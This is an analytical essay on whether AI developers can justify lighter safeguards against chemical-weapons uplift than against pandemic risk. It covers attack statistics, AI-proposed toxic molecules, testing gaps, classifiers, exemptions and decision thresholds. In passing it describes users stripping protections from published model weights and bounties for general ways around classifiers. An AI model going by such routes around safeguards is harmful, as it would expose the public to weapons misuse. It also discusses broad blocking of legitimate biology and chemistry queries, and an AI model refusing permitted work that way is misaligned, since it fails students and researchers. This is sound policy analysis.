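Chemical attacks would have to become far more frequent to match the pandemic risk in the example. In Binder's data, attacks by private groups killed about two people each on average. At that rate, 100 extra deaths a year would take 50 extra attacks a year, whereas the Global Terrorism Database recorded three to five chemical incidents a year in 2020 and 2021. Governments and developers would almost certainly notice a tenfold increase, which supports Anthropic's view that a campaign of attacks gives more warning than a pandemic.

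There is no public sign of such an increase among Anthropic's users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not chemical weapons. This is weak evidence, because the company published selected cases and could have missed others.

Noticing more attacks also helps only if somebody responds. In *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a 2026 post about "red lines" for AI, Manheim argues that developers keep passing the limits they set and then debating the definitions. A commenter on the post raises the worry that people would treat dozens of deaths in an AI-enabled chemical attack as just one more crossed line. If so, the first attacks might not lead to stronger safeguards, and the detection argument would be much weaker.

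### If AI makes each attack deadlier

The maximum number of casualties depends on the chemical and the amount released, so AI could raise it by helping someone find a more toxic chemical or make a larger amount. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) showed that a model built to find medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules.

Commenters on Manheim's post disagreed about what this result means. One said it refuted the claim that chemists had already found all the practical agents. Another replied that the model had mostly rediscovered known agents, and that the rest might be impossible to make in quantity or useless as weapons. The second commenter is right that a predicted molecule is far from a weapon, but a guess about unstudied molecules does not show that none of them would work.

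AI could make attacks deadlier without discovering anything new, by supplying expertise that private groups have lacked. The bounded-harm argument therefore has to be based on the harm a group could do with AI, rather than on past attacks carried out without it.

A tenfold rise in deaths per attack would make the two risks in the example equal. But AI can't make a poison contagious, so even after a large increase, the worst chemical attack would kill far fewer people than the worst pandemic.

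### Materials and hands-on skill

A commenter who disagreed with Manheim called the threat from AI in this area "basically negligible". They argued that no model can replace controlled materials, specialised equipment and laboratory experience, and that a mass-casualty attack needs industrial quantities. They cited Aum, which reportedly spent about $30 million on its main sarin plant. A reply in the same thread disputed that cost would stop a small group, and said chemical engineers would disagree too. Both sides claimed to have spoken to experts, but neither named any.

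Aum had money but still fell short of its planned output, which supports the sceptical commenter more. But the sect also failed to hire the specialists it wanted, so expertise was one of its obstacles. In February, Anthropic explained that it was concentrating on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge could speed up their development much more than that of nuclear or radiological weapons, for which access to materials is the greater obstacle.

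Anterola and colleagues show why such obstacles do not cancel out uplift. They calculate the chance that an attack requiring several steps will succeed by multiplying the chances of completing each step. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting the knowledge it needs and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of managing the practical work. Its overall chance of success is 1 per cent. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 4 per cent.

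The practical obstacle keeps the overall chance below 5 per cent, however good the AI model is, but AI has made success four times as likely. The need for materials and hands-on skill therefore limits the risk AI can add but doesn't make it negligible. AI might also improve the chance of completing the practical work, for example by helping someone understand why an experiment failed.

There is little evidence on how much hands-on skill AI can replace. In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people did basic biology lab tasks, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The model gave no measurable advantage, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think. With so few participants and such simple tasks, the trial is weak evidence even for biology. Models have also improved a lot since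 then.

Obstacles of this kind also exist for biological weapons, so they support less precaution over chemical weapons only if the chemical obstacles are greater. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that advances in biotechnology had lowered some of the material barriers to biological weapons. If chemical barriers have not fallen as much, this is a second reason, besides contagion, to prioritise biological weapons.

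### What biological tests can miss

Developers can judge whether a model helps with chemical weapons only if they test for it. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that tests for pandemic risk are a poor substitute because developing a chemical weapon takes different technical steps. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread. They also criticise companies that publish pandemic tests without reporting whether the same models could help with chemical attacks.

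Manheim makes a similar complaint more bluntly, writing that companies need to stop ignoring the "C" (chemical) in "CBRN". The post quotes Anthropic as focusing mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, and OpenAI as citing biological harm to justify safeguards.

AI companies take some precautions against chemical weapons, so it is an exaggeration to say they ignore them. Anthropic had chemists rate its models in September 2026, and its classifiers cover both chemical and biological weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* describes developers and government institutes as treating a major chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern. But critics are right that most of the effort has gone into biological weapons. For example, Anthropic has offered up to $45,000 to outsiders who find a general way around its classifiers,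 and as of February 2026 it judged their attempts using eight questions, all of them biological.

Hersman and Nelson's point about testing does not depend on how many people a chemical attack could kill. A casualty ceiling limits the harm from a successful attack, but it doesn't measure how much a model raises the chance of success. Assuming that uplift is smaller for chemical weapons than for biological ones could be misleading, because experts in the Amazon trial rated the model's help more highly for chemical weapons.

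### Whether chemical attempts come before biological ones

Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who tries using AI for chemical or explosive terrorism could be practising for a later biological attack. If they are right, developers who ignore chemical misuse could miss an early sign of biological misuse, which is more dangerous.

Aum's history only partly supports this. The sect released sarin in 1994 and 1995, but it had been trying biological agents since 1990, so its chemical attacks were not practice for its biological ones. Aum does show that the same group may pursue both, so a developer that caught such a group asking about chemical weapons might also prevent a biological attack, even if the group had tried biological weapons first.

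This is a stronger reason to monitor chemical requests than to block every doubtful one. A developer can investigate a suspicious account without refusing thousands of ordinary chemistry questions. Monitoring is also valuable even if chemical attacks themselves aren't catastrophic, so bounded harm is little reason to weaken it.

### Biological agents that do not spread

Anthrax is a hard case because it does not spread from person to person but could still kill up to 3 million people, by the Office of Technology Assessment's highest estimate. Such attacks are therefore a much smaller threat, as Mowshowitz describes them, only when compared with the worst pandemics. Hersman and Nelson include non-contagious biological agents among the threats that developers neglect.

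Defenders of the argument could reply that the harm from anthrax is still bounded, so ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applies to it. This answers the objection, but it makes the bound much less important in deciding how much precaution to take. If anthrax attacks occurred at a rate of 0.00001 a year and each killed 3 million people, the expected harm would be 30 deaths a year, three times the chemical figure in the example. A developer using these figures would guard against anthrax more strictly than against chemical weapons, even though neither spreads from person to person.

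Developers should base their precautions on how much harm an attack could plausibly do and how likely AI is to make it happen. Contagion is the main reason some agents could do far more harm than others, but using it as the only test would put anthrax in the same category as chlorine.

### The cost of safeguards

There would be no reason to relax safeguards for any weapon if they had no downsides, but research on poisons often has good purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure medicine that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about toxins would also block research like this.

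Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, then had to work on restoring legitimate uses. It also lets some customers use its models without the classifiers after a manual review. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Exemptions reduce the burden on researchers, but someone has to review each organisation, and every exempt user is another possible route to misuse.

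Blocking chemistry questions as broadly as Anthropic first blocked biology questions could affect even more people than the biology block did. Students, pharmacists, farmers and water engineers all have ordinary reasons to ask about toxic chemicals. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much chemical safeguards hinder legitimate users, so this part of the argument is plausible but unmeasured.

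Filters can get in the way of legitimate work, which is a good reason to avoid very broad ones but a much weaker reason to avoid narrow ones. A chemistry student loses almost nothing when a model refuses to help plan an attack. A developer can therefore take less precaution against chemical weapons in general and still refuse the most dangerous requests.

### Whether to test, when to act and how strictly

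The bounded-harm argument treats three decisions developers have to make as one: whether to test a model for chemical uplift, how much evidence should trigger safeguards, and how strict those safeguards should be. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* makes a similar distinction by treating testing before release as a way to inform decisions about the other safeguards, which are filtering training data, further training, monitoring and access controls.

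Bounded harm gives developers almost no reason to skip chemical tests. A test doesn't restrict legitimate users, and without one a developer can't estimate uplift, which the rest of the argument depends on. It may still be reasonable to spend more on biological tests than on chemical ones. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack classified information about who is seeking such weapons, so governments need to help design the tests.

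The argument has more force when it comes to the evidence needed for action. Suppose that a safeguard would prevent *H* expected deaths a year if a model really provides uplift, and that its cost is as bad as *C* deaths. If *q* is the probability that the model provides uplift, the safeguard is worthwhile when:

*q* × *H* > *C*

In the invented example, *H* is 10 for chemical weapons and 100 for pandemics. If *C* is 5, the developer should act against pandemic risk once the probability of uplift passes 5 per cent, but against chemical risk only once it passes 50 per cent. The developer could reasonably restrict biological help because tests could not rule out uplift, but wait for more positive evidence of uplift before restricting chemical help in the same way.

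The cost of the safeguard matters just as much. If *C* is only 0.5, the developer should act against chemical risk at a probability of 5 per cent. Developers should therefore apply cheap chemical safeguards on fairly weak evidence, even if they wait for stronger evidence before using expensive ones.

Developers also have to avoid moving the threshold whenever a model approaches it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but such changes are easier to defend if the developer makes them before seeing the test results.

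Bounded harm also supports less strict safeguards once a developer has decided to act. Suppose a basic safeguard prevents 80 per cent of the expected harm and a much stricter one prevents 99 per cent. The stricter one would prevent another 1.9 deaths a year from chemical weapons, or 19 from pandemics. If its added drawbacks were as bad as five deaths a year, it would be worthwhile for pandemics but not for chemical weapons.

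Some safeguards can't be stricter for one subject than for another. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its knowledge of both chemistry and biology, so security strong enough for pandemic risk also protects against chemical misuse. Developers would therefore save little on security by taking less precaution with chemistry. The savings would come mainly from relaxing filters and refusals, which they can adjust by subject.

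Safeguards are also much harder to adjust after a developer has published a model's weights. Anterola and colleagues note that users can then copy the model and remove its protections, which could expose the public to more harm than access through a company's own service. A company that runs its own model can start with lighter chemical safeguards and tighten them if attacks increase. Published weights can't be recalled, so the developer has to test for chemical uplift before release instead of relying on early attacks as a warning.
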